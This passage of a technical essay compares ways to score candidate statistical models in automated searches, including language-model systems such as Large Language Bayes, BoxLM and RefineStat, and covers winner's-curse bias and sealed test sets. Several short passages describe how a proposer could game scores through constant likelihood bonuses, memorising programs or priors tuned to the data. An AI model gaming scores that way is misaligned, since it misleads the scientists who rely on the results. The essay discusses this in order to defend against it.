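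4. It repeats this with larger powers until the power reaches one, then multiplies the average weights together to estimate the evidence.

This method does not assume a bell curve and can follow several peaks at once, but it can miss a narrow peak if none of the early draws land near it. *Model Discovery Agent* uses either this method or the BIC. For models with random hidden states, such as its simulated neurons, it mostly estimates the likelihood by sampling too, which adds a second source of noise.

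Basic versions of importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo give estimates whose average is exactly the evidence. The 1/K bound on lucky winners therefore applies to these estimates too, and the chance that an estimate is at least K times the true evidence is at most 1/K. With 1,000 models, the chance that any model's evidence is overestimated by a factor of 100,000 or more is at most 1%.

### Laplace against sequential Monte Carlo

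*Comparing Methods for Estimating Marginal Likelihood in Symbolic Regression* (Leser, Bomarito and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the choice of estimation method matters for formulas found by machine. It estimates the fractional score, which works with flat priors, using both the Laplace approximation and sequential Monte Carlo.

The first tests used small formulas designed to be difficult. One was the constant θ² + θ³, which several values of θ can fit. The Laplace estimates hardly varied from run to run when the optimiser found the highest peak, but were biased when it stopped at a lower one. Another formula squared its parameters and had a ring-shaped posterior. The Laplace approximation fitted a bell curve to one side of the ring and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Sequential Monte Carlo was more accurate on these problems, but its estimates varied more.

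Leser and colleagues then took 43 formulas that Operon, a symbolic regression program, had produced for a standard set of physics equations. One was θ₀x₁ + θ₁(θ₂x₂ − 1)² + θ₃, whose posterior had several peaks and a curved shape. For this formula, the Laplace estimates varied more than the sampled ones because they depended on where the optimiser started. Across all 43 formulas, the two sets of scores were correlated but different, and the researchers warn that the two methods could lead a search to select different formulas. They did not run a search, so the comparison does not show how often the selections would differ or how much accuracy would be lost.

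The amount of computation required usually determines which estimation method researchers use. Bomarito and Leser (2025), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling*, describe the Laplace approximation as orders of magnitude faster but less accurate for many common formulas. They still used it to score each formula in a population of 2,000 because they assumed that running sequential Monte Carlo on every candidate would take too much computation.

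### The winner's estimation error

Random errors of about 1 nat matter little when comparing two models whose log evidence differs by 10 nats. They matter more in a large search, because a model can rank first through an overestimate. Suppose 1,000 models have the same evidence and their log evidence estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The highest estimate is then about 3.2 nats too high on average, which corresponds to overstating the evidence by a factor of about 25.

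| Standard deviation of the error | Winner of 1,000 overrated by | Winner of a million overrated by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 nats | 1.0 nats (factor of 2.6) | 1.5 nats (factor of 4.3) |
| 1 nat | 3.2 nats (factor of 25) | 4.9 nats (factor of 130) |
| 3 nats | 9.7 nats (factor of 17,000) | 14.6 nats (factor of 2 million) |

Real differences between the models reduce the effect. If the true log evidence of the 1,000 models varies with a standard deviation of 3 nats, an error of 1 nat inflates the winner's estimated log evidence by only about 1.0 nat on average. The danger is therefore greatest late in a search, when many of the remaining candidates are small variations on one good model.

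This is a form of selection-induced bias, but estimating the winner's evidence again with fresh random numbers removes it without new data. A search that stores each score and never recalculates it will keep a lucky candidate at the top and may build many later candidates from it.

Repeating the calculation does not remove an error that comes from how a model is written. For 20 heads, the Laplace estimate is 2.5 nats too high if the program uses θ and almost right if it uses log odds. A search can therefore come to favour whichever way of writing models raises the score.

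### Large Language Bayes

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, presents a system that relies on estimated evidence for programs that a language model has written. The user describes a problem in plain English and supplies the data. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs in Stan. Domke typically used 1,024.
2. The system discards programs that do not compile and fits the rest by Markov chain Monte Carlo.
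3. For each program, it fits a bell curve to the mean and covariance of the posterior draws, and uses that curve as q in an importance-weighted evidence bound.
4. It combines the programs' predictions, weighting each program by the exponential of its bound.

The language model's probability for each program is the model prior. The weights do not include this prior because the language model already writes probable programs more often.

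In one test, the data recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days. A plain average of the programs gave a 57% chance of rain the next day, while the weighted average gave 79% because it was dominated by a single program that tracked several days of weather. In a polling problem, one of 568 working programs received essentially all the weight. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, found the same concentration in three tests on losses from natural disasters, where the top program had a weight of at least 0.998. The weighted average can therefore behave much like a search that keeps only the top-scoring program, and errors in the highest scores matter for the same reason.

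Domke recognised that the bounds could distort the weights. A shortfall that is the same for every bound cancels, so the weights are distorted only if the shortfall varies among the programs with high posterior probability. Domke also pointed out an error that depends on the code. When a Stan program restricts a normal prior to positive values, Stan does not rescale the prior to make up for the missing half, which lowers the log evidence by 0.69 nats for no statistical reason. A program with five such priors would lose 3.5 nats, which reduces its evidence by a factor of 32.

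### One model, two scores

*Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) measured how much the score can depend on how a program is written. The main example is a textbook problem about the effects of coaching in eight schools. Each school has an estimated effect yⱼ with a known error σⱼ. The model assumes that the true effects θⱼ are normally distributed around a shared mean μ with standard deviation τ, with priors on both μ and τ.

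A programmer can write this model in two standard ways. The centred version draws each θⱼ directly from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The non-centred version draws a standard normal number zⱼ and then sets θⱼ = μ + τzⱼ. Both programs define the same model. Xu confirmed that their log densities agree to within rounding error at 200,000 points after the change of variables. Both have the same exact log evidence, −31.311.

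In the centred version, the school effects must lie close together when τ is small and can spread out when τ is large. This gives the posterior a funnel shape, which a bell curve fits badly. The non-centred version largely removes the funnel for these data. Xu first used a bell curve that ignores correlations between parameters. With K = 1, the bound was −33.41 for the centred program and −31.61 for the non-centred one, so the non-centred program received 6.1 times as much weight, even though both express the same model. Xu then repeated the test with the published procedure, in which the bell curve matches the posterior's full covariance.

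| Model | Type of bell curve | K | Non-centred weight divided by centred weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | Simple | 1 | 6.1 |
| Eight schools | Simple | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| Eight schools | Published procedure | 20 | 1.9 |
| Eight schools | Published procedure | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| Simulated data, 64 groups | Simple | 1 | 31.9 |
| Simulated data, 64 groups | Published procedure | 20 | 8.9 |
| Success counts out of 20, 8 groups | Simple | 1 | 0.48 |
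| Event counts, 8 groups | Simple | 1 | 0.41 |
| Normal data with small errors | Simple | 1 | 0.25 |

In the last three rows the bias is reversed and the centred program gets more weight, so always choosing the non-centred form would not solve the problem. The largest ratios come from a cruder method than the one Domke used, so 1.9 and 8.9 are the fairer figures for judging Large Language Bayes. Xu calculated the bell curve's mean and covariance exactly, which should make these two figures somewhat favourable to the system.

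### When a worse model ranks higher

When the bound is low, a model's score falls below its true log evidence. Any rival that scores between these two values will outrank the model despite having less evidence. With the simple bell curve and K = 2,000, the centred eight-schools program scores −32.116, while its true log evidence is −31.311, a gap of 0.805 nats. Xu compared the program with nine simpler models whose evidence has an exact formula, such as one in which all the schools have the same effect. Eight of the nine scored within this gap and wrongly ranked above the program.

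In these reversals, the best rival was only about 0.14 nats behind, a Bayes factor of 1.2, which is too small to show a clear preference. Under the published procedure with K = 20, the window is 0.67 nats wide, enough to reverse a Bayes factor of nearly 2. But a search that keeps only the top scorer chooses between models on differences this small. The bias can also be systematic, because the bounds are usually tight for simple models but often loose for models with several levels.

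Xu also shows that such errors can change any model's posterior probability by at most tanh(Δ/4), where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest shortfalls among the models compared. For the published procedure on eight schools, this limit is 17 percentage points with K = 20 and 6 with K = 2,000. Tightening the bound for only one model can make the comparison less accurate. If two models have shortfalls of 10 and 9 nats, their comparison is off by only 1 nat, but correcting only the first would wrongly favor it by 9 nats.

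To see which form language models use, Xu asked six of them to write programs for three problems: the eight schools, household radon levels by county, and baseball batting averages. The models wrote 360 programs in all, 20 per model for each problem.

| Language model | Centred share of classified programs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88% |
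| GPT-5.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% |

The shares exclude 32 programs that had no hierarchy or fitted neither pattern. Two scientists with the same data and hypothesis could get different scores because they used different language models, and with GPT-5.5 the score could change from one run to the next. Xu classified the programs but did not run them through the full system, and asked for them in a different programming language and without Domke's worked examples. The survey shows that both patterns are common, but it does not measure how often they change a final conclusion.

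### Rewriting a program to check its score

One possible fix is to detect programs that define the same model and give them the same score. Xu tried this by simulating data from pairs of programs and testing whether the results differed. The test could not reliably distinguish a normal distribution from one with slightly heavier tails, so using it to merge programs would give some different models the same score.

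Xu's repair instead generates alternative versions of each program from templates whose algebra someone has checked. The system checks numerically whether the densities match after the change of variables, computes a bound for each version that passes, and keeps the highest. Since every bound is below the same true log evidence, the highest is the closest to it. The repair raised the centred eight-schools score from −32.116 to −31.326, and all eight rivals returned to their correct places.

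The templates cover only the choice between centred and non-centred forms, so they cannot, for example, match a program that keeps a hidden variable with one that integrates it out. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates also brings back a small winner's error, so the noise must be much smaller than the differences between versions.

### Safeguards for the finalists

A search can score most candidates with a fast method and the leaders with a more accurate one. Leser and colleagues recommend this approach, with the Laplace approximation as a filter and sequential Monte Carlo for close comparisons. The second method should make different assumptions from the first, because repeating the Laplace approximation would repeat its bias. If ten finalists are equally good and their new estimates have errors of 0.3 nats, choosing the highest estimate overrates the winner by only about 0.5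 nats. The finalists should include every candidate within several nats of the top, but this cannot recover a good model that the fast method discarded early.

An upper bound on the evidence can reveal errors that a lower bound alone would miss. Averaging log R over draws from q gives a lower bound, while averaging it over draws from the posterior gives an upper bound. If one model's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the ranking is settled, and if the ranges overlap, the search should report a tie. Large Language Bayes already has posterior draws for each program, so the upper bound would take little extra computation. It can fail if the sampler has missed a peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues also point to tighter pairs of bounds, which Roger Grosse and others derived in 2015 from a method similar to sequential Monte Carlo.

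Programs should also report the estimation error beside each score. People rarely do this, according to *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics* (Micaletto and Vehtari, 2025), which studies bridge sampling, a popular method that compares posterior draws with draws from a bell curve fitted to them. *Overlap, Not Moments* (Micaletto, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, the number of draws bridge sampling needs is inversely proportional to the overlap between the posterior and the fitted curve.

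Micaletto and Vehtari tested a formula for the method's standard error on 41 models and a series of increasingly difficult regressions. Its 95% intervals contained the reference value 93% to 98% of the time when the formula gave less than 0.3 nats, but only 18% to 44% of the time when it gave about 1 nat. The formula cannot give more than about 1.05 nats, however bad the estimate is. For a separate 933-parameter model of state voting, it gave about 1.0 nats, but repeated estimates had a standard deviation of 4.8 nats.

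A small standard error rules out only random error. In Xu's test of the published procedure, the standard errors were below 0.01 nats, yet the centred program's bound with K = 20 was 0.67 nats too low.

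## Cross-validation and other predictive scores as the objective

Instead of computing evidence, a search could rank candidates by how well they predict data not used to fit them. This avoids the integral over the prior and removes most of the penalty for vague priors. But the search would still pick the highest of many noisy scores, and the proposer might still have had access to the data.

### Leave-one-out and K-fold scores

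Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) removes one data point, fits the model to the rest, and records the log probability that the fitted model gives to the missing point. It does this for every point and adds up the results:

LOO = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Here y₋ᵢ is all the data except yᵢ. The total divided by n estimates the log predictive score for a new observation. In Fong and Holmes's theorem, this average is only the first of the n terms that add up to the log evidence.

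For the coin that gave 12 heads in 20 tosses, the unknown-bias model with a uniform prior gives each left-out head a probability of 12/21 and each left-out tail 8/21. The log probabilities sum to −14.4 nats, compared with −13.9 for the fair coin. LOO therefore favours the fair coin by 0.6 nats, while the evidence favours it by 0.9. With 16 heads, LOO favours the unknown-bias model by 2.9 nats and the evidence favours it by 2.3. LOO gives the unknown-bias model a higher score than the evidence does in both cases because it never scores a forecast made from the prior alone.

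K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K groups and leaves out one group at a time, so it needs K fits instead of one per data point. Ten groups are a common choice. Each fit uses less data than the final model will, so the score slightly underestimates how well that model will predict.

Both scores are much less sensitive to wide priors than the evidence is. In the earlier problem with one extra term θ, if the estimate is z standard errors from zero, the sample is large and the prior is wide, LOO favours including the term by about z²/2 − 1 nats. At z = 2.5 that is 2.1 nats, or 8 to 1, whether the prior is 10 or 1,000 standard errors wide. The evidence favours the term by 2.2 to 1 when the prior is 10 standard errors wide, but favours leaving it out by 44 to 1 when the prior is 1,000 wide.

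### Removing a point without refitting

Fitting a model n times is often too slow for a search. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, set out a fast alternative called Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, or PSIS-LOO:

1. Fit the model once to all the data and draw many parameter values θ from the posterior.
2. To remove yᵢ, weight each draw by 1/p(yᵢ|θ), which cancels the factor that yᵢ contributed to the posterior.
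3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which describes the tails of other distributions, to the largest weights, and replace those weights with values from the fitted curve.
4. Use the weights to average p(yᵢ|θ) over the draws, and take the logarithm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every point and add up the results.

The third step is necessary because the full posterior is typically narrower than the posterior without one data point, as *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* explains. A few draws from the edge of the full posterior may then get enormous weights and dominate the average.

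The fitted curve's shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. If k̂ is above 0.7 for a point, the shortcut may be unreliable there. Such a point also has a large influence on the model's predictions, so an analyst should check whether it contains an error or reflects something the model leaves out.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) also needs only one fit. For each data point, it takes the log probability under the model fitted to all the data and subtracts the posterior variance of log p(yᵢ|θ), which corrects for using the point in both fitting and scoring. Sumio Watanabe proved that WAIC and LOO agree in large samples. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) leaves WAIC out because its error can matter in smaller samples.

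Since LOO is a sum over data points, a program can estimate its standard error from how much the terms vary. To compare two models, it uses the differences between their scores at each point. Analysts have usually treated the error as normally distributed since at least the 1980s, but Vehtari (2020), in *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations*, remarks that surprisingly little theoretical work has examined whether this is valid. The post introduces a paper in which Tuomas Sivula, Måns Magnusson and Vehtari found that the estimated error can be too small when two models are very similar. McLatchie and Vehtari therefore advise extra care whenever the total scores differ by less than 4 nats.

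### A score that ignores unknown constants

The Hyvärinen score was designed for models whose probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. For one continuous measurement y with predictive density p(y), it is

H = 2 × (d²/dy²) log p(y) + [(d/dy) log p(y)]²

and lower values are better. Multiplying p(y) by a constant adds a constant to log p(y), and its derivatives stay the same. The arbitrary height of a flat prior therefore drops out. In the earlier example with a flat prior, switching from millimetres to metres reversed the Bayes factor, but the Hyvärinen score prefers the larger model in either unit.

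This property would also help against some likelihood hacking. A program whose scores total M gains log M, which does not depend on the data, so it gets the same Hyvärinen score as its normalized version. A constant bonus of 9.2 nats, for example, would not change the score. The formula requires smooth densities, however, so the binary data in Karwowski and colleagues' main experiment would need a different version.

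The score does not protect against memorising. A normal distribution centred on the recorded value with standard deviation s scores −2/s², which improves without limit as s shrinks, and much faster than a log score does.

It can also keep useless terms. Applied to a whole dataset at once, with a flat prior on θ, it ranks the larger model higher whenever z² exceeds 2. If θ is zero, that happens 16% of the time, regardless of sample size. Philip Dawid and Monica Musio showed in 2015 that scoring the observations one at a time, each given the earlier ones, can fix this. In this example, the simpler model's average lead then grows with the logarithm of n.

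### The dispute over leave-one-out

LOO favours the more complex model when z²/2 − 1 is positive, so it has the same threshold as the whole-dataset Hyvärinen score, z² = 2. It can never favour the simpler model by more than about 1 nat in this problem, because z² cannot be negative. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, consider this limit a serious defect.

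Their first example is a general law, such as "all ravens are black". Suppose the rival model gives the proportion of black ravens a uniform prior. After n black ravens and no others, the evidence favours the law by n + 1 to 1, so a thousand ravens give 1,001 to 1. Under LOO, the rival gives each missing raven a probability of n/(n+1) of being black. It loses about 1/n nats per raven, so the law's total lead over n ravens approaches only 1 nat. Gronau and Wagenmakers convert this lead into a weight for the law, which never exceeds about 73% however many black ravens are observed.

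The limit also depends on the prior. With a prior that favours low proportions of black ravens, it can be 5 nats, or 148 to 1. With the Jeffreys prior, which favours proportions near 0 and 1, it is half a nat, and the lead falls towards that limit as more black ravens are observed. Gronau and Wagenmakers obtain the 1-nat limit again for a coin that lands heads exactly half the time and for measurements whose average is exactly zero. They explain that training improves the flexible model more than the simple one, which has nothing to fit.

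In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) call this a "known and essentially unimportant property". In each example, the larger model contains the smaller one, and with enough data its estimate of θ converges to the value that the smaller model assumes. They see little difference between reporting that the best fit is a fair coin and reporting that it is a coin with θ of about one half. If neither model scores clearly better, they would average the models or expand them, and for prediction they would usually keep the larger one, provided it had sensible priors and passed its checks.

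They also object that the examples assume one of the candidate models is true, which is almost never the case in practice. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the best of several approximate models of evolution, and recommends leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO).

Vehtari and colleagues concede other weaknesses. LOO assumes that future data will resemble the data in hand, so if 99.9% of ravens are black and a sample contains no white ones, LOO cannot account for them. It can also mislead when observations depend on one another, as in a time series. Because it is noisy, it is a poor way to choose between models that differ only slightly, especially when there are many.

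Stacking turns LOO scores into model weights by choosing the weights that give the best combined forecast. Replying to a recommendation of this method, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, split a coin's possible biases into low, middle and high ranges and treated each range as a model. After 10 heads in 20 tosses, the middle range had a posterior probability of 99%, but stacking gave it zero weight. An equal mixture of the low and high ranges gave each left-out toss a probability of 0.498, slightly better than the middle range's 0.479. The mixture forecasts well, but its weights are useless for judging which range contains the bias. Gronau and Wagenmakers argue that scientists usually want to compare theories, and that prediction is a means to that end.

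Much of this dispute is about what the score is for. If θ is zero, estimating it from 10,000 measurements adds only 0.00005 nats to the expected loss per forecast, so a model chosen by LOO can keep an unnecessary term and still predict almost as well as the model without it. LOO also detects small real effects with fewer measurements than the evidence does. In the earlier example with a true mean of 0.1, LOO needs about 100 measurements, on average, to start favouring the model that estimates the mean, which is also when that model starts to forecast better. The evidence needs at least five times as many.

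But when somebody will read an equation as a mechanism, each unnecessary term is a false claim. If a search tests ten useless terms, each with a 16% chance of being kept, the chance of keeping at least one is 82%. The problem is worst when the simple model is exactly right. The psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Suyog Chandramouli pointed out in the same exchange that LOO can converge on the true hypothesis if the hypotheses do not overlap, as when the simple one allows a small range around zero and the other excludes that range.

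### What a large search does to predictive scores

Suppose a search evaluates 1,000 equally good models on 100 test points, and the errors in their average scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per point. The top-scoring model will look about 0.32 nats per point better than it is, or 32 nats over the whole test set. With a million models, the overestimate rises to about 0.49 nats per point, and reducing it to 0.01 nats per point would take about 240,000 test points.

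Similar models make similar errors, which reduces the effect. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best of 1,000 models gains only about 0.1 nats per point over the others. The reduction is smaller in a search that tries many unrelated mechanisms, because their errors are less similar.

LOO has the same weakness, although it uses every point for testing. Suppose a search can choose from 1,000 useless terms and adds whichever one raises the score most. That term will raise the LOO score by about 5 nats on average, above the 4-nat guideline for comparing two models. With a prior 100 standard errors wide, the log evidence would rise by about 1.3 nats. Its harsher penalty happens to give some protection here, but a proposer that tuned the prior would remove it.

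Cawley and Talbot found overfitting of this kind when they tuned settings by cross-validation. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, tested for it when choosing variables for a regression. They simulated datasets of 100, 200 or 400 points with 100 variables, of which 15 mattered. For most scores, the search started with no variables and kept adding whichever one improved the score most. They repeated each test on 50 datasets and measured how well the chosen models predicted 1,000 new points.

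With 100 data points, maximising the ten-fold cross-validation score or WAIC produced models that predicted about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse. These scores worked reasonably well only with 400 points. Choosing the model with the highest posterior probability, which combines evidence with a model prior, did much better. In these tests, replacing the evidence with cross-validation would have made the overfitting worse.

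The comparison was not entirely even, because the model prior favoured small models and cross-validation had no equivalent. The prior probably explains some of the advantage. The true model was also among the candidates. But Piironen and Vehtari also tested five real datasets, including one with 2,000 gene measurements from only 62 tissue samples. Models with the highest posterior probability still tended to predict better than those chosen by cross-validation or WAIC, although they did poorly on some datasets.

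No selection method beat an average over all the models. The best way to get a smaller model was projection, which fits the small model to the average's predictions instead of to the data, so its scores vary less between datasets. Piironen and Vehtari stress that a selection score needs to rank the models correctly but doesn't need to be unbiased. A slightly biased score with little noise can rank them better than a noisy unbiased one.

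They also found that cross-validation is safe for choosing how many variables to include after another method has ranked them. With 100 variables, this compares 101 models, whereas a complete forward search compares about 5,000.

All these calculations assume that cross-validation hides the test points, which may not be true when a language model has seen the data. Cross-validation refits a program's parameters without the held-out point but doesn't rewrite the program, so the memorising model gets a perfect LOO score. A less extreme program might contain ten useless coefficients, each with its prior concentrated on the estimate from the full dataset. If the test points were hidden, each coefficient would lower the LOO score by half a nat on average, but instead each raises it by half a nat. The PSIS shortcut also cancels only the factor from the line that observes yᵢ, so any influence yᵢ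 has elsewhere in the program remains.

### Correcting the winner's score

McLatchie and Vehtari propose a cheap way to tell whether a winner's lead could be luck. It takes the LOO scores that a search has already computed and works as follows:

1. Subtract the score of a simple baseline model from each of the K candidates' scores.
2. Estimate the spread σ of these differences from the upper half, since that is where the winner comes from.
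3. Calculate how far above zero the highest of K random draws with that spread would typically be. For 1,000 candidates, this is about 3.3σ.
4. If the best candidate's lead is smaller than this, treat the candidates as equally good.

In a test on 100 data points with models that each added one useless variable, the threshold closely matched the average lead of the best model over 100 repetitions. When one of 100 candidates contained a real effect, the winner's score was too inflated to rely on until the true coefficient reached about 0.3. Even so, the chosen model predicted almost as well as the best one available.

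In a search that adds one variable at a time, the inflation can build up at each step. McLatchie and Vehtari subtract 1.5 times the threshold from any gain that falls below it. They use 1.5 rather than 1 because leave-one-out scores tend to be too high on datasets where the model actually predicts worse. The figure comes from a single published example, and they acknowledge that it is a rule of thumb.

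In simulations with 100 variables, the corrected scores showed fairly accurately where additional variables stopped helping, though they still understated the inflation with only 100 data points. On four real datasets, the correction was too small in some places and too large on one set of sonar readings, but stopping at the highest corrected score gave small models that predicted well. The correction takes seconds or minutes, while a single cross-validated search in these experiments could take hours.

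The method assumes that the errors are independent and roughly normal, and that most candidates are no better than the baseline. It includes a check for extreme tails, which needs at least ten candidates, but an automated search could easily violate the other assumptions. Its later candidates are revisions of earlier winners, so their errors are related, and K does not count the programs that the proposer would have written if the scores had been different. The threshold is useful for showing that a lead is within the range of luck, but a lead above it is weaker evidence when the proposer has been learning from the scores.

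### Language models that search by leave-one-out

The statistician George Box described modelling as a loop of building a model, criticising it and revising it. Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman automated this loop with two language models in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*. Their system, BoxLM, scores programs by leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO).

RefineStat does a similar job with a single small language model. In *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025), the search takes these steps:

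1. The language model writes the priors and the likelihood of a PyMC program. The system checks each statement and resamples any that uses an unknown distribution, a wrong parameter name or an impossible value.
2. The system fits the program and runs seven checks. Five of them look for problems in the posterior sampling. The sixth is the k̂ diagnostic, and the seventh is whether the LOO score is finite.
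3. If a program passes fewer than five checks, the language model rewrites its likelihood or its priors.
4. Among the programs that pass at least five, the system returns the one with the highest LOO score.

The statement checks raised the share of programs that ran from about 10% to between 45% and 50%. The reliability checks were also useful. On one simulated dataset, a language model without RefineStat wrote a program with a LOO score of −21.6, better than the expert program's −26.5. But its sampling had failed to converge, so the score was unreliable, and a search based only on the score would have kept the program.

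Kanda and colleagues compared the systems on five small datasets. They took BoxLM's scores from its own paper and ran RefineStat with a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Dataset | Expert's program | RefineStat | BoxLM with GPT-4 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 |
| Lengths of 27 dugongs | 22.4 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Peregrine falcon numbers, 1964–2003 | −112.6 | −114.3 | −173.1 | −133.3 |
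| Deaths after infant heart surgery | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts | −26.5 | −23.4 | – | −35.0 |

BoxLM slightly outscored the expert on three of its four datasets but scored 60 nats lower than the expert on the fourth, the falcons. RefineStat nearly matched the expert on the falcons but did much worse on the dugongs. These results show that language models, including some small enough for anyone to run, can write competitive statistical programs.

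RefineStat's results are weaker evidence that its search found better explanations. It reports the same scores it used to choose the winning models, so selection biases them somewhat. A lead of 0.3 nats on eight schools is far too small to interpret. The falcon data are a time series, and LOO predicts each year partly from later years. The datasets are also well known, and the language models may have seen them in training. Kanda and colleagues changed how the data and prompts looked and got similar results with one model, which makes simple recall less likely but does not rule it out.

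### Testing the winner on data the search has not used

Nested cross-validation tests the whole search, including the step that writes the models. With ten groups of data, it works like this:

1. Set aside one group, and hide it from the proposer as well as from the fitting program.
2. Run the complete search on the other nine groups, using any score, and keep the winner.
3. Score the winner on the hidden group.
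4. Start again with a fresh proposer and a different hidden group, and average the ten results.

The average estimates how well this kind of search performs on slightly less data. It does not test one particular model, because the ten searches may return ten different equations. The method requires ten extra searches, which may be impractical if each involves thousands of calls to a language model. The proposer must also start each search without memory of earlier ones, because that memory could include the points that are now hidden.

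A sealed test set is simpler. The scientists set aside part of the data before the search begins, run the search once on the rest, and score only the winner on the sealed part. This tests the model they will use. With 100 sealed points and an error of 0.1 nats per point, the score is noisy but has no upward bias from selection. If they instead test ten equally good finalists and keep the best, its score will be about 0.15 nats per point too high on average. The search also can't use those 100 points, which matters when data are scarce.

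Held-out data stop being independent of the search as soon as a result on them influences another proposal. Ten yes-or-no answers about whether a model beat the previous best can lead a proposer to any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, final models. In the worst case, this inflates the winner's score as much as choosing the best of 1,024 models would. A single score reported to three decimal places can carry about as much information as those ten answers.

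Operators who need to reuse a test set can limit the information they release about it. The Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, releases a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin. In the same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing a model's training and test scores and releasing a noisy version of the test score only if the two differ by more than a threshold. Both methods allow a test set to be reused more times, but each answer still reveals some information about it, so operators need to set a limit on the number of queries in advance.

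Newly collected data offer the strongest test. The scientists freeze the winning program, including its priors, and then make the new measurements. The proposer cannot have memorised them. Nested cross-validation and a sealed part of a published dataset cannot guarantee this, because the proposer's training text may include the data. The scientists can also change the conditions, for example by switching off a gene, to test the mechanism as well as the forecast. Collecting new data is usually the most expensive option, and for some subjects, such as the history of an economy, it means waiting years.

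These options work best in sequence. LOO or evidence can narrow thousands of candidates to a few, a sealed test set can check the selected model, and a new experiment can test it again before anyone relies on the result. Nested cross-validation is most useful when there is too little data to set aside a test set and the search is fast enough to repeat.

| Score | Sensitivity to the prior | Overfitting under search | Recovery of a true model on the list | Cost per candidate |
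|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | High, and wide priors keep their penalty | Yes, unless a model prior covers the whole search | Usually, with enough data and proper priors | High, because of the integral |
| LOO | Low for wide priors, but the proposer can exploit priors it writes from the data | Yes, severely when data are few | Not reliably if a larger candidate contains the true model | n fits, or one with PSIS |
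| K-fold | Similar to LOO | Yes | Same weakness as LOO | K fits, often ten |
| WAIC | Similar to LOO | Yes | Same weakness as LOO | One fit |
| Hyvärinen score | Unaffected by unknown constants, so it allows improper priors | Yes, with unlimited rewards for narrow spikes | Not reliably on the whole dataset at once; better one observation at a time | Derivatives, plus repeated updating if done one observation at a time |
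| Log predictive score on a sealed test set | Low once the training data are informative | None from selection if used once | Limited by the size of the test set | One fit, plus the data set aside |

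## Averaging over models instead of picking one

MacKay held that comparing models does not mean choosing one. On that view, a search can keep all its candidates and average their predictions, weighting each by its model's posterior probability. Mattei describes this as ordinary Bayesian inference in a single "expanded model", which draws a model from the model prior, then that model's parameters, and then the data. If the priors are right, choosing the most probable model minimises the chance of choosing the wrong one, while averaging minimises the expected squared error of a prediction.

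### What a mixture guarantees

Give each candidate Mₖ a weight wₖ before the data arrive, with the weights adding up to one. The evidence for the whole mixture is

p(D) = Σ wₖ p(D|Mₖ)

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives, for every candidate j,

log p(D) ≥ log p(D|Mⱼ) + log wⱼ

If a candidate Mⱼ has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the mixture's log evidence is at most 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 nats below that of Mⱼ. Log evidence is the sum of the log scores of one-step forecasts, so forecasting with the mixture loses at most 13.9 nats in total compared with using Mⱼ from the start. Over 1,000 forecasts, that is at most 0.014 nats each on average. The forecaster never has to identify Mⱼ, because Bayes's theorem moves weight towards candidates that have predicted well.

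This holds for every dataset, whether or not the true model is on the list. Selection also doesn't bias the mixture's score, because the mixture is a single model fixed in advance. But the mixture's evidence is an average of its members' evidence, so it is never higher than the best member's. A search that included the mixture as a candidate and kept only the top scorer would therefore discard it.

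The strength of the guarantee depends on the model prior. In an earlier example, a fixed penalty per character gave a 100-character program a log weight of −416 nats. If that program gains 0.02 nats per observation on its rivals, the bound guarantees no benefit from including it until about 21,000 observations. The bound does not cover models left off the candidate list, because their weight is zero. It also uses each candidate's full evidence, so if the right equation has very wide parameter priors, the mixture's early forecasts can be as poor as that equation's.

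A limit on the total loss is weak protection against a rare disaster, because the whole loss can fall on one forecast. Suppose Mⱼ has a weight of one in a million and assigns probability 1 to some event, while every other candidate assigns it probability 0. The mixture then gives the event a probability of one in a million, and loses 13.8 nats if it happens.

The guarantee covers only prediction. Chance can still give nearly all the weight to one of several equally wrong models, as with the 40% and 60% coins. If a proposer writes Mⱼ after seeing the data, the inequality still holds, but its "forecasts" include results the proposer already knew.

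### Weights chosen for prediction

Posterior weights answer the question of which model produced the whole dataset. If none of them did, the weights usually settle on the nearest one, even when a blend would predict better. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose the weights for prediction instead:

1. For every candidate and every data point, compute the leave-one-out probability p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ, Mₖ).
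2. Find the weights, none negative and adding up to one, that maximise Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ, Mₖ).
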